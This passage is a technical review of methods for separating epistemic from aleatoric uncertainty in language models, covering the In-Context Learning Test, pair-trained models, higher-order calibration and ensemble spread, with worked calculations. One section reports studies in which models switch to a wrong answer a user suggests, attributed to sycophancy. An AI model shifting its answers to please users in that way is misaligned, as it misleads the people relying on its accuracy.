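The probes are trained on a larger model's labels, so they can't be trained this way for the strongest model available. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore also tried a method that uses only the model under study. They put a possible answer in the prompt and measure the model's resulting confidence in its prediction. For example, if the prompt contains "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden" followed by "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", a model that has not learned where Vänern is should predict "Sweden", provided it treats the question as having a single answer. But after "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", the sentence "Sweden has beautiful ___" can still continue with "cities" or "lakes".

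Language models can use information in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Ahdritz and colleagues named their method the In-Context Learning Test (ICLT) after it.

### The procedure

ICLT has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and take its k most probable next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a new prompt consisting of the original text, the candidate, a document separator and the original text again. (Another separator goes at the very beginning.)
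3. Run the model on each new prompt and compute the entropy of its next-token distribution.
4. Take the lowest of these k entropies as the score. A low score counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

The separator is a special token that marks the start of a document in the model's training text, so the two copies look like two documents. Ahdritz and colleagues reason that a fact the model does not know would be the same in every document that mentions it, so the model should carry it over from the first copy to the second. When the text could plausibly continue in several ways, the second document need not continue as the first did.

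In their blog post, they work through the Vänern prompt with made-up probabilities. The entropies here follow from those probabilities:

| Hint in the prompt | Sweden | Norway | Europe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.52 bits |
| Sweden | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.57 bits |
| Norway | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.57 bits |
| Europe | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.57 bits |

The score is 0.57 bits, far below the original 1.52. The false hint "Norway" lowers the entropy as much as the true one, so ICLT can indicate that the model lacks a fact but not what the fact is.

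Ahdritz and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B on an open-ended prompt, a short text about Bulgurluk, a village in Turkey, that ends with "The village is ___". When they gave the model one of its own top candidates as a hint, its predictions changed much less than on a factual prompt about which city 36–42 Coney Street is in. To illustrate the effect on the score, suppose the model gives four continuations 25% each, and a hint raises the hinted one to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each. The entropy then falls only from 2 bits to 1.92. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-picked both prompts.

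ICLT needs no training, but it is slower than a probe. With ten candidates, the model has to process ten extra prompts, each about twice as long as the original, to score a single token.

### A model trained on coin tosses

Ahdritz and colleagues first checked whether a language model can learn to copy selectively. They invented a language in which questions and answers are made of bits. The first bit of each question gives its type, the next bits identify the question, and the answer is a single bit. If the first bit is 0, one coin toss fixes the answer permanently, so a model can memorise it. If the first bit is 1, a new coin toss decides the answer every time the question appears.

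They trained a model with about 100 million weights on sequences of such questions, in which the same question sometimes appeared twice. This repetition makes selective copying worthwhile. For a fixed-answer question that the model has not memorised, copying the earlier answer cuts the loss from 1 bit to nearly 0. For a redrawn answer, copying does harm. A model that put 90% on the earlier answer would have an average loss of

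½ × log₂(1/0.9) + ½ × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.74 bits,

compared with 1 bit for an even split.

After training, the model gave both answers roughly equal probability on new questions of either type. When the prompt already contained the question with an answer, the model adopted that answer for fixed questions, whether it was right or wrong, but stayed at about fifty-fifty for redrawn questions.

So ordinary next-token training can produce the behaviour that ICLT relies on. But this test is much easier than real text, because one bit at a known position marks the type of question. In English, the model would have to infer from the wording whether one answer is correct or many are acceptable, and many tokens fall between these two cases.

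### Results on LLaMA

For the test on real text, Ahdritz and colleagues used the same gapped Wikipedia task as for the probes:

| Smaller / larger model | Entropy band | Entropy alone, AUROC | ICLT, AUROC | ICLT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.71 | 67% |
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 3–4 bits | 0.52 | 0.71 | 66% |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.68 | 66% |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 3–4 bits | 0.54 | 0.70 | 68% |
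| LLaMA 30B / 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.55 | 0.61 | 60% |

ICLT clearly beats plain entropy on LLaMA 7B, but it is far behind the linear probe, which scores 0.94 and 0.93 in the 2 to 3 bit band. Computing the ICLT score requires no labels, but flagging tokens requires a cut-off, and Ahdritz and colleagues learned theirs from labelled tokens.

The result for LLaMA 30B is discouraging because ICLT is meant to work on models with no larger counterpart. But one pair of models can't establish a trend, and some labels may be wrong because LLaMA 65B has memorised open-ended passages. If LLaMA 30B does not copy the hint on such a passage, its behaviour is correct but counts as an error under the label.

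The opposite error in the labels also affects the score. Ahdritz and colleagues list three prompts on which LLaMA 30B was unsure but ICLT indicated epistemic uncertainty in LLaMA 7B. Two of them involve the Yemeni population figure and the date of Anastas Ngjela's death. The larger model probably lacked these facts too, so ICLT may have been right. The third is about Australian Irish Sign Language and ends "three schools were established and used AISL". The sentence could end there or continue in several ways, so ICLT was probably wrong.

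ICLT also wrongly indicated aleatoric uncertainty on some prompts where LLaMA 30B was certain. One describes the 1921–22 City Cup in Northern Irish football and ends with "The". The larger model may have been certain because articles about old football seasons tend to share a template, even though many next words seem possible to a reader.

ICLT doesn't depend on a larger model's knowledge, so Ahdritz and colleagues suggest applying it to the larger model before using that model to label tokens for a probe. ICLT could then remove tokens where the larger model lacks a fact. But its AUROC on LLaMA 30B is 0.61, so it would also remove many good labels.

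### Learning from the hint, or just repeating?

Language models often repeat text that they have already seen in a prompt, whatever it is about. If ICLT's score reflected only this habit, it would not be evidence of selective learning. Ahdritz and colleagues changed the prompts in several ways, always with LLaMA 7B/30B in the 2 to 3 bit band:

| Version of ICLT | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 |
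| Separator made of an end marker and a start marker | 0.67 |
| Separator made of an end marker only | 0.62 |
| No separator | 0.56 |
| Model completes the hinted sentence before the second copy | 0.70 |
| Irrelevant text between the hint and the second copy | 0.64 |
| Only the most probable candidate as a hint | 0.65 |
| Top 5 candidates | 0.67 |
| Top 20 candidates | 0.68 |
| Random tokens as hints | 0.61 |

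The original version scores 0.68 with 63% accuracy here, whereas the main results give 0.71 and 67% for the same models and entropy band. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may come from a different sample of test tokens. Differences of 0.03 or less between versions therefore mean little, and a user could probably avoid most of the computation by testing only the top candidate.

Removing the separator has the largest effect, reducing ICLT to the level of plain entropy. This fits Ahdritz and colleagues' explanation. Within a single document, a sentence that starts exactly like an earlier one usually continues like it too, so a model would be likely to copy the hint on both kinds of token. A separator makes such repetition less likely, so the amount of copying can differ between factual and open text.

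The results with random hints are harder to explain as learning. A prompt such as "Vänern is the largest lake in purple" contains no plausible answer, so a model that copied only credible information should ignore it. ICLT would then do about as well as plain entropy, which has an AUROC of 0.56. It scores 0.61, keeping 0.05 of the original version's 0.12 advantage, or roughly 40%. AUROC gains are not additive, so this percentage is only a rough guide, but a good part of the signal doesn't seem to depend on a believable hint.

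The effect that remains with random hints could come from a general tendency to repeat that is stronger in factual contexts, or from showing the model the same context twice. The score can't distinguish these because it uses only the entropy, not which token the model now favours. If a random hint made the model more confident in "Sweden", the score would fall just as if the model had copied "purple".

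Irrelevant text after the hint lowers the score by only 0.04. The hint therefore still has an effect when the second copy doesn't immediately follow it, but this could happen whether the model is learning from the hint or repeating it out of habit. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that ICLT is not very sensitive to what the context contains. That makes it robust but also weakens the case that the model is learning a particular fact.

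### Why ICLT fails on Pythia

On Wikipedia, with labels from Pythia 12B, ICLT has an AUROC of 0.54 for Pythia 70M, 0.53 for 410M and 0.54 for 1B. Plain entropy does as well or better, at 0.60, 0.59 and 0.54. These tests use only about 1,000 to 2,300 tokens each, so chance could shift an AUROC by roughly 0.02 to 0.04. On the Pile, ICLT does little better, with 0.58 for 70M, 0.61 for 410M and 0.54 for 1.4B.

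Ahdritz and colleagues found that Pythia models of all sizes tend to repeat the context word for word, regardless of the prompt. Entropy therefore falls sharply whether a token's uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, so the minimum entropy no longer distinguishes the two.

They suspect that the document separators used in training are responsible. LLaMA has different tokens for the start and end of a document, while Pythia has only an end token. When they replaced LLaMA's start token with its end token, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.62, which is still higher than Pythia's scores on Wikipedia. The choice of token may therefore explain part of the failure, but probably not all of it. Some of the Pythia models tested are also much smaller than LLaMA 7B. A proper test would require two models that differ only in how their training text separates documents.

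A linear probe on Pythia 1.4B reaches 0.87 on Wikipedia, so the model's embeddings distinguish most of the tokens even though its copying does not. ICLT can detect the distinction only if it affects whether a model copies the hint.

### Suggestibility in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated ICLT on models from 2025 or 2026, but several later studies test the related idea that models are more suggestible when they lack knowledge. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, took it from ICLT and from a theory of repeated answers published the same year. They had Qwen3-8B generate ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then asked it separately whether each answer was correct. They measured its confidence in an answer as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

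If only one answer can be right, these confidences should add up to at most about 1. The total was often higher, and its mean and median were higher on questions that the model had answered wrongly. Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct overconfidence by dividing each confidence by the total. If a model gives 60% to each of two birth years for the same person and 0% to every other year, the total is 1.2, and each 60% becomes 50%.

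They attribute the high totals to suggestibility, meaning that the model trusts an answer more because it appears in the prompt. But the model can't rate an answer it hasn't been shown, so the experiment has no comparison without a hint. A tendency to say "Yes" when unsure would produce the same totals.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, did measure the model's answers before giving a hint. They sampled answers to multiple-choice questions from seven models, 50 times per question for GPT-5.4 and 100 times for the others. They then offered a new option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between it and its original answer. The average rates of switching were:

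| Questions | Model had given the same answer every time | Model's answers had varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29% | 40% |
| Medical treatment | 25% | 35% |
| Economics | 10% | 38% |
| Business | 16% | 30% |

Models switched more often under uncertainty in nearly every combination of model and subject. The largest difference was for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, where the rate rose from 7% to 77%, while Olmo 3.1 32B showed no increase on business questions. Models also switched in 10% to 29% of cases where they had been completely consistent, so ignorance can't be the only cause. Guo, Yan and colleagues attribute these cases to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users that models acquire from training on human feedback. They did not check this by testing models without that training.

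The difference between the two columns doesn't prove that hints push uncertain models harder, because an equally strong push changes an undecided model's probabilities more. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" on three reasoning models with 2 to 4 billion weights. They measured the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer, ln(p/(1−p)), and found that the average change was roughly constant for starting probabilities between 10% and 90%.

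For Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average. An increase of 2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4:

| Probability before the hint | Probability after the hint | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 45 points |
| 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| 80% | 97% | 17 points |

Although the push is the same in every row, the probability of the suggested answer rises most where it started low. Measuring suggestibility by changes in probability or by answer switches can therefore make this arithmetic effect look like a greater tendency to learn.

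The same experiments suggest that models generally tend to follow hints. On a question with four options, a source that is right 25% of the time gives no information, so its hint should not change the odds. Qwen and Gemma moved towards the suggested answer anyway, even when the prompt stated that the source was never right. They also moved slightly towards suggestions from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". So following a hint is weak evidence that a model treats it as information. It can also be harmful. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading context could make models more confident in wrong answers.

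But susceptibility also varied from question to question in a consistent way. Across the 800 pairs of a question and a suggested answer tested on each model, the effect of the dog's hint correlated with the effect of the friend's hint at 0.78 to 0.89. So something about the question and the suggested answer, other than the answer's starting probability, affects how far a model follows a hint. Missing knowledge could be part of it, though the study did not test this.

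All these later studies use questions with a right answer, so they can test only half of ICLT's hypothesis and don't show whether models resist hints when many continuations are acceptable. They also use models trained as assistants, whereas the ICLT results come from models trained only to predict text.

A constant push could nevertheless explain part of ICLT's success. The entropy band ensures that the smaller model starts with similar entropy on all tokens, but distributions with the same entropy can have different shapes. Take two distributions with about 2 bits each, and let a hint raise the log-odds of the most probable token by 2 in both:

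| Distribution before the hint | Most probable token after the hint | Entropy after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Four tokens at 25% each | 71% | 1.3 bits |
| One token at 60%, six at 6.7% each | 92% | 0.6 bits |

ICLT would rate the second case as much more epistemic, although the model followed the hint equally strongly in both. If the smaller model more often gives one token a clearly higher probability than the rest on epistemic-like tokens, ICLT would beat plain entropy even without selective copying. Using the probability of the most likely token as a score would test this, but Ahdritz and colleagues do not report that comparison. Measuring the change in the hinted token's log-odds, rather than the minimum entropy, would test more directly whether the model copies more readily when it lacks a fact.

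## What other methods need no larger model?

ICLT puts a possible answer in a model's prompt and checks whether the prediction changes. Such a change can reveal missing knowledge. The exact argument for this depends on having two answers to the same question from people who did not influence each other.

### What a second answer reveals

Suppose two people independently answer a question x, and p is the true distribution of answers. The probability that the first gives y₁ and the second gives y₂ is then a product:

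p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x).

A model that has learned p gains nothing from seeing the first answer before it predicts the second, so if its prediction improves, it hasn't learned p. A hint should therefore help a model that lacks the fact needed for "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" but make little difference after "Vänern is ___".

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with coins. A model may predict heads with 50% probability because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. The table compares three coins: a fair one, one with either two heads or two tails, and one that lands on the same side 90% of the time, though which side is unknown. The model's first prediction is 50% heads in all three cases.

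| | Fair coin | Two heads or two tails | 90% heads or 90% tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% | 50% | 41% |
| Heads, tails | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| Tails, heads | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| Tails, tails | 25% | 50% | 41% |
| Entropy of the pair | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1.68 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |

The mutual information in the last row is the number of bits that one toss reveals about the other:

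I(Y₁; Y₂) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂) − H(Y₁, Y₂).

Each toss alone has 1 bit of entropy, so the fair coin gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits and the two-headed or two-tailed coin gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the fair coin and entirely epistemic for the other.

The epistemic part of the mixture in the last column is 0.53 bits, the KL divergence from the coin's true distribution to the 50/50 prediction. One earlier toss provides only 0.32 bits of this, because a single toss doesn't show for certain which way the coin is biased. The mutual information approaches 0.53 bits as the number of earlier tosses increases.

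These calculations assume that the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated. A model that repeats whatever is in its prompt would show the same dependence between answers even if it lacked no knowledge.

### Asking the same model again

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposed iterative prompting, which applies the independence argument to a model without retraining it. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers added to the prompt each time.

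The mutual information between these answers gives a lower bound on the model's error. Let Q be the model's joint distribution over two successive answers, Q₁ and Q₂ its distributions for each answer alone, and P the true distribution. If true answers are independent, the divergence from the truth splits into three parts:

KL(Q ‖ P × P) = I(Y₁; Y₂) + KL(Q₁ ‖ P) + KL(Q₂ ‖ P).

None of the three terms can be negative, so the left side is at least as large as the mutual information. P is unknown, but the mutual information depends only on Q, which we can estimate by sampling answers. The divergence here is from the model to the truth, the reverse of the KL term in the cross-entropy split, so the two are not interchangeable.

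A low value proves little, because the mutual information is zero even when a model confidently places Vänern in Finland every time. The whole error is then in the other two terms. A high value does prove that the model is wrong about pairs of answers, but the model may still be right about the original question. For example, a model could give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but then assign 80% to whichever side its prompt already mentions. The mutual information would be 0.28 bits, although the model's first prediction is exactly correct. This could happen in practice, because models move towards hints even when the prompt describes their source as never right.

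Iterative prompting aims to measure only epistemic uncertainty and needs no labels, training or access to embeddings. It does need repeated calls to the model and, for free-form answers, a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers count as the same.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues deal with unwanted copying by training a model on questions that each have two independent answers. The model learns to predict both answers with the usual log loss, and it is given the first answer when it predicts the second. Copying lowers the loss only where the first answer contains information that the model lacks. The invented coin-toss language that Ahdritz and colleagues used to check ICLT creates the same incentive.

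After training, one answer y is enough for the test. The model computes its probability twice, first as p₁ with only the question in the prompt, and then as p₂ with y already there as somebody else's answer. Johnson and colleagues use two measures:

epistemic variance = p₁(p₂ − p₁)

confidence = p₁ / p₂.

For heads on the fair coin, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, so the variance is 0 and the confidence is 1. For the coin that has either two heads or two tails, p₁ is still 0.5 but p₂ is 1, so the variance is 0.25 and the confidence is 0.5.

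A test with language shows why the ratio is useful. Johnson and colleagues trained a small model, with 19 million weights, on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers are random true statements about the digit, so they vary in wording and content. Digits far from the decimal point appear less often in training, and the model has not learned digit 2,506. These are some of its answers for that digit:

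| Answer | p₁ | p₂ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| That's spelled S E V E N | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.09 |
| That is spelled with 5 letters | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
| That's the number six | 1.0% | 3.3% | 0.29 |
| That's an even number | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |

After the model has seen an answer, it still gives the same answer a probability of only a few percent, because a second person would probably phrase it differently. This remaining spread is aleatoric, and dividing by p₂ corrects for it. For three of the four answers, the resulting confidence is close to what we would expect if the model didn't know the digit. One digit in ten is a seven, three in ten have names with five letters, and half are even. The exception is six, which gets a confidence of 0.29 although only one digit in ten is a six.

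### What the pairs guarantee

If the model is calibrated on pairs, the epistemic variance equals the average squared difference between p₁ and the true probability of the answer. In the 90% coin example, p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.82, so the variance is 0.16. The true probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1. Both differ from p₁ by 0.4, so the average squared difference is also 0.16.

The variance also limits how often the model can be far off. The model's probability differs from the true one by √(variance/β) or more in at most a fraction β of cases. For example, if the variance is 0.0005 and β is 5%, the two probabilities are within 0.1 of each other at least 95% of the time.

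A second guarantee limits the share of answers that the true process would never give, which Johnson and colleagues call statistical hallucinations. This share is at most 1 minus the average confidence, so a system that only gives answers with a confidence above 0.95 would produce such errors less than 5% of the time.

Both guarantees are averages over inputs that the model treats alike, so they do not apply to any single question. They also assume calibration over all pairs of answers, which the π model did not fully achieve. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit, as the theory predicts. But some confidence values were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers produced values of about 10,000 or more. Filtering by distance from 1 still removed false statements at least as well as the usual methods based on answer probability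 or on grouping answers by meaning.

For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues don't need to assume calibration. They use a separate set of questions with two answers each to measure how far off the model's variance estimates are, and widen the intervals accordingly. The corrected intervals hold for any true distribution.

Another test of the variance used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labelled by at least 50 people. The best pair-trained model estimated an average squared error of 0.054, summed over the ten classes, and the actual error was 0.052. On a harder version with extra classes and scrambled images, the estimate rose to 0.153 and the actual error to 0.150. An ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 on both versions.

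Another experiment shows that epistemic uncertainty can come from missing input. Experts crossed a simulated frozen lake while avoiding a dangerous patch whose position they could see. A model trained on pairs of expert routes received the patch's position only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the confidence filter rejected every route across the lake and kept the safe routes around it. The uncertainty counts as epistemic because the experts had information that the model lacked.

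### From pairs to mixtures

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from two answers to any number. Gustaf Ahdritz, who co-wrote the paper on linear probes, wrote it with researchers from Apple and Stanford. Their model predicts a mixture, which is a set of possible distributions over answers with a weight for each, instead of a single distribution.

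In their example, a model gives a 50% chance that the bone in an X-ray needs a cast. If the scan is ambiguous, the right mixture contains only the 50% distribution. If the scan clearly shows whether the bone needs a cast but the model can't tell, the right mixture puts equal weight on 0% and 100%, which also averages to 50%.

For a mixture of distributions r with average r̄, the total uncertainty is

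H(r̄) = average H(r) + average KL(r ‖ r̄).

The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second is the epistemic one. Many earlier methods, including ensembles, use this formula, but it doesn't guarantee that the mixture is correct. Higher-order calibration requires that, across all inputs for which the model predicts a given mixture, the true distributions form that same mixture. When this holds, the aleatoric estimate equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty across those inputs, with no assumptions about the data.

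Ordinary data with one label per scan can't show whether a model meets this condition, because half the labels in the group are "cast" whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. Two independent opinions per scan reveal the difference, since doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

Two independent yes-or-no labels per input are enough to measure one kind of aleatoric uncertainty exactly. If the true probability of "yes" is r, the two labels differ with probability 2r(1 − r). Twice the rate of disagreement is therefore the average Brier entropy, 4r(1 − r), which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin. Estimating the average entropy in bits accurately takes more labels per input, because it depends on finer details of how r varies across inputs.

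Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, dividing images into 100 groups by a network's top class and its confidence. They built each group's mixture from the labels for half of the images and tested it on the other half. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image, even well beyond two. The images with the largest epistemic share were mostly unusual views of objects that people recognise easily. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that annotators had disagreed on.

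The guarantee covers a whole group, so a model that ignores its input can meet the condition, just as it can be calibrated in the ordinary sense. Such a model would give the same aleatoric estimate for an ambiguous scan as for a clear one.

### Why ordinary text is a problem

Pair prediction and higher-order calibration both separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and they have stronger theoretical support than the 2024 probes. But they need several independent answers to the same input, and a long passage of text normally has only one continuation. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning, which could work for a set of questions but would be much harder for every token of free text.

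The number of possible next tokens is another obstacle, because the amount of data that Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues need for their guarantee grows with the number of possible sets of labels. Ignoring order, there are 55 possible pairs of labels with ten image classes, but about 512 million possible pairs of tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000. The data requirement applies to each group of inputs separately. Meeting it is enough to ensure the guarantee, but less data may be enough in practice.

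A stronger model can supply more answers, a possibility Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues mention for training a small model to imitate a large one. But this requires a larger model again, and the guarantee would then apply to that model's distribution, which reflects any gaps in its knowledge.

### Clarifying the question

A different approach assumes that a question may have several answers because it is ambiguous. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example "Who is the president of this country?" in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They generate clarifications, such as a statement that the country is the United States, ask the model again with each clarification added, and average the predictions.

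If C is the clarification, the total uncertainty splits as follows:

H(average prediction) = I(Y; C | X) + average H(Y | X, C).

The first term measures how much the predictions differ between clarifications, and Hou and colleagues treat it as aleatoric. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear, which they treat as epistemic. These labels are reversed in an ensemble of models, where disagreement between models counts as epistemic.

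Some invented cases with two equally likely clarifications show what the method does:

| Case | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has learned both presidents' names | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Model gives both names 50% for either country | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Question about the next toss of a fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The first two results are sensible, but the method misclassifies the coin. The question about the coin is already clear, so the method attributes all the remaining uncertainty to missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues accept that their epistemic estimate is valid only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they focus on the aleatoric term.

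This assumption is reasonable for many factual questions but not for next-token prediction. "Vänern is ___" can continue in many ways even though its meaning is clear. The split also depends on the quality of the clarifications. If they omit one possible meaning of a question, the method counts some of the question's ambiguity as epistemic uncertainty.

Hou and colleagues developed the clarification method after a simpler approach failed. They had put different worked examples in ChatGPT's prompt and treated the resulting predictions as an ensemble, but on AmbigQA the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for ambiguous and clear questions. They report that clarification gives reliable estimates on several language tasks. It works with any trained model without access to its weights, but every clarification requires another call to the model.

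### Measuring the spread of embeddings

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, use the model's internal states without training a probe. They sample ten answers to a question and take the embedding of each answer's last token from the middle layer. They then measure how many different directions the embeddings point in.

To do this, they arrange the embeddings as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the embeddings extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, the effective rank is

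exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way and 10 if ten embeddings of equal length are all perpendicular to one another. If five answers share one embedding and the other five share another perpendicular to it, it is 2. A nine-to-one split gives about 1.75, so a single stray answer has a large effect.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the measure can pick out wrong answers on four sets of questions. These are the average AUROCs, compared with semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups:

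| Model | Effective rank | Semantic entropy | Entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.764 | 0.759 | 0.616 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.755 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.774 | 0.637 |

Effective rank is hardly more accurate than semantic entropy, but it doesn't need a second model to compare the meanings of answers. It also needs no labels. The paper dates from October 2025, but all three models are from 2023.

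The method does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If someone asks a model ten times for a sentence about Lake Vänern, the answers can differ in meaning however much the model has learned about it. Effective rank would then be high, just as it would be if the model were guessing at a fact. A measure of total uncertainty can do well on the test questions because they have reference answers. Wang and colleagues discuss aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they use "aleatoric" to mean the randomness of the model's own generation, not the variety of acceptable texts.

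### Training a probe on a model made ignorant

The best language models now answer many test questions correctly, so a correctness probe may be trained on too few wrong answers to learn how uncertainty appears in the embeddings. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) solve this by damaging a copy of the model, training the probe on the copy's embeddings, and then applying it to the original.

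Hager and colleagues damage the copy in one of two ways. Unlearning reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the loss on selected questions. Dropout adds noise by randomly switching off parts of the attention layers. The probe transfers only if the copy stays close to the original, so they use low learning rates and stop the unlearning early.

Hager and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 with 8 to 14 billion weights. For unlearning, they used 11,679 easy science questions from SciQ. They trained the probes on 1,000 other easy questions, half about science and half about common sense. The undamaged models answered more than 90% of these correctly. The common-sense questions served as examples on which the damaged copy should still be confident.

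Hager and colleagues chose the amount of damage without using any difficult questions. They picked the setting where the probe's predictions varied most, because a probe that gives every answer the same confidence is useless. On difficult science questions, the resulting probes were notably better calibrated than probes trained on the undamaged model, and they lost little on easy questions.

Unlearning is meant to create epistemic uncertainty, because the questions stay the same and only the model changes. Hager and colleagues contrast this with ambiguous or unanswerable questions, which would create aleatoric uncertainty. But their probe predicts only whether an answer is correct, so it does not separate the two kinds. Training the probe also requires questions with known answers.

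A damaged copy could still remove the need for a larger model in the 2024 labelling scheme. The copy would act as the smaller model and the undamaged original as the larger one. A probe trained on the copy's embeddings could then run on the original, for which no stronger model may exist. Hager and colleagues did not test this. It would work only if facts that a model has unlearned leave the same signs in its embeddings as facts it never learned.

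## Does the probe hold up against ensembles and known answer distributions?

A long-standing way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of models and compare their predictions. The models may differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and often the order of the training examples. They should make similar predictions when the training data determine the answer, but may guess differently when the data don't. If three models name three different countries after "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", at least two of them haven't learned the fact. Agreement is harder to interpret, because all three may have failed to learn the same fact.

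### What an ensemble can detect

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure disagreement by pooling the members' predictions. For each token t, they average the logarithms of the probabilities that the S members give it, then rescale the results so that they sum to one:

q̄(t) = (1/Z) · 2^[(1/S) Σ log₂ q_s(t)].

Z is the sum of the values before rescaling. The pooled distribution q̄ never has a higher loss than the members' average, and the ensemble spread is the difference between the two. In a single context the spread equals −log₂ Z, so we can compute it from the predictions without knowing the next token.

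If p is the true distribution, the members' average epistemic uncertainty has two parts:

average KL(p‖q_s) = −log₂ Z + KL(p‖q̄).

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread, −log₂ Z, the visible part, because it shows up as disagreement among the members. The rest, KL(p‖q̄), is invisible. It is the error that remains after pooling, including every error that all members share.

Here are some invented cases with two members and two possible next tokens, A and B:

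| Members' probabilities for A | What really follows | Average epistemic uncertainty | Visible | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | Always A | 1.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% and 50% | Always A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 20% and 20% | Always A | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 80% and 20% | A or B, equally often | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |
| 50% and 50% | A or B, equally often | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

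When both ensemble members give A 50%, the spread is zero whether they lack a fact or are exactly right. It is also zero when both favour the wrong token to the same degree. A positive spread means at least one member is wrong, because two different predictions can't both match the true distribution. The spread is therefore a lower limit on the members' average epistemic uncertainty, but it can be far below the actual value.

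Ensemble members share errors for several reasons. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues emphasise capacity, arguing that if no model of a given size can represent the true distribution, comparing models of that size won't reveal the shortfall. If a fact is missing from the training data, every member trained on that data will also lack it.

In practice, the invisible part is larger. For the Qwen models, the fitted curves and the best estimate of the irreducible loss imply that an ensemble would reveal about 14% of the epistemic uncertainty at 1 billion weights per member and about 20% at 14 billion. Extrapolating to a trillion weights gives 33%, with a range of 17% to 42% depending on the irreducible loss. The share grows because making the Qwen models ten times larger reduces the invisible part by about 47% but the visible part by only about 24%. For Pythia and Delphi, the extrapolated share at a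 trillion weights is only about 20%.

Ensembles are also expensive, since each member needs its own training run. A cheaper approach is to train one model most of the way and then branch it into several, but this removes much of the disagreement. In experiments with small character-level models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the share of the spread lost is about

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

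Branching ensemble members halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread between them, and branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. Members that differed only in LoRA weights added to a late checkpoint had only a quarter to a half as much spread as fully trained branches from the same point. The 2024 ensemble baseline used 14 fine-tuned versions of one output layer, so it was probably a poor test of what ensembles can do.

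### Spread, entropy and the probe on the same contexts

The comparison in which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a linear probe worse than plain entropy also included ensemble spread. For each context x, they estimated the members' average epistemic uncertainty as

e(x) = (1/S) Σ KL(r_x‖q_s,x),

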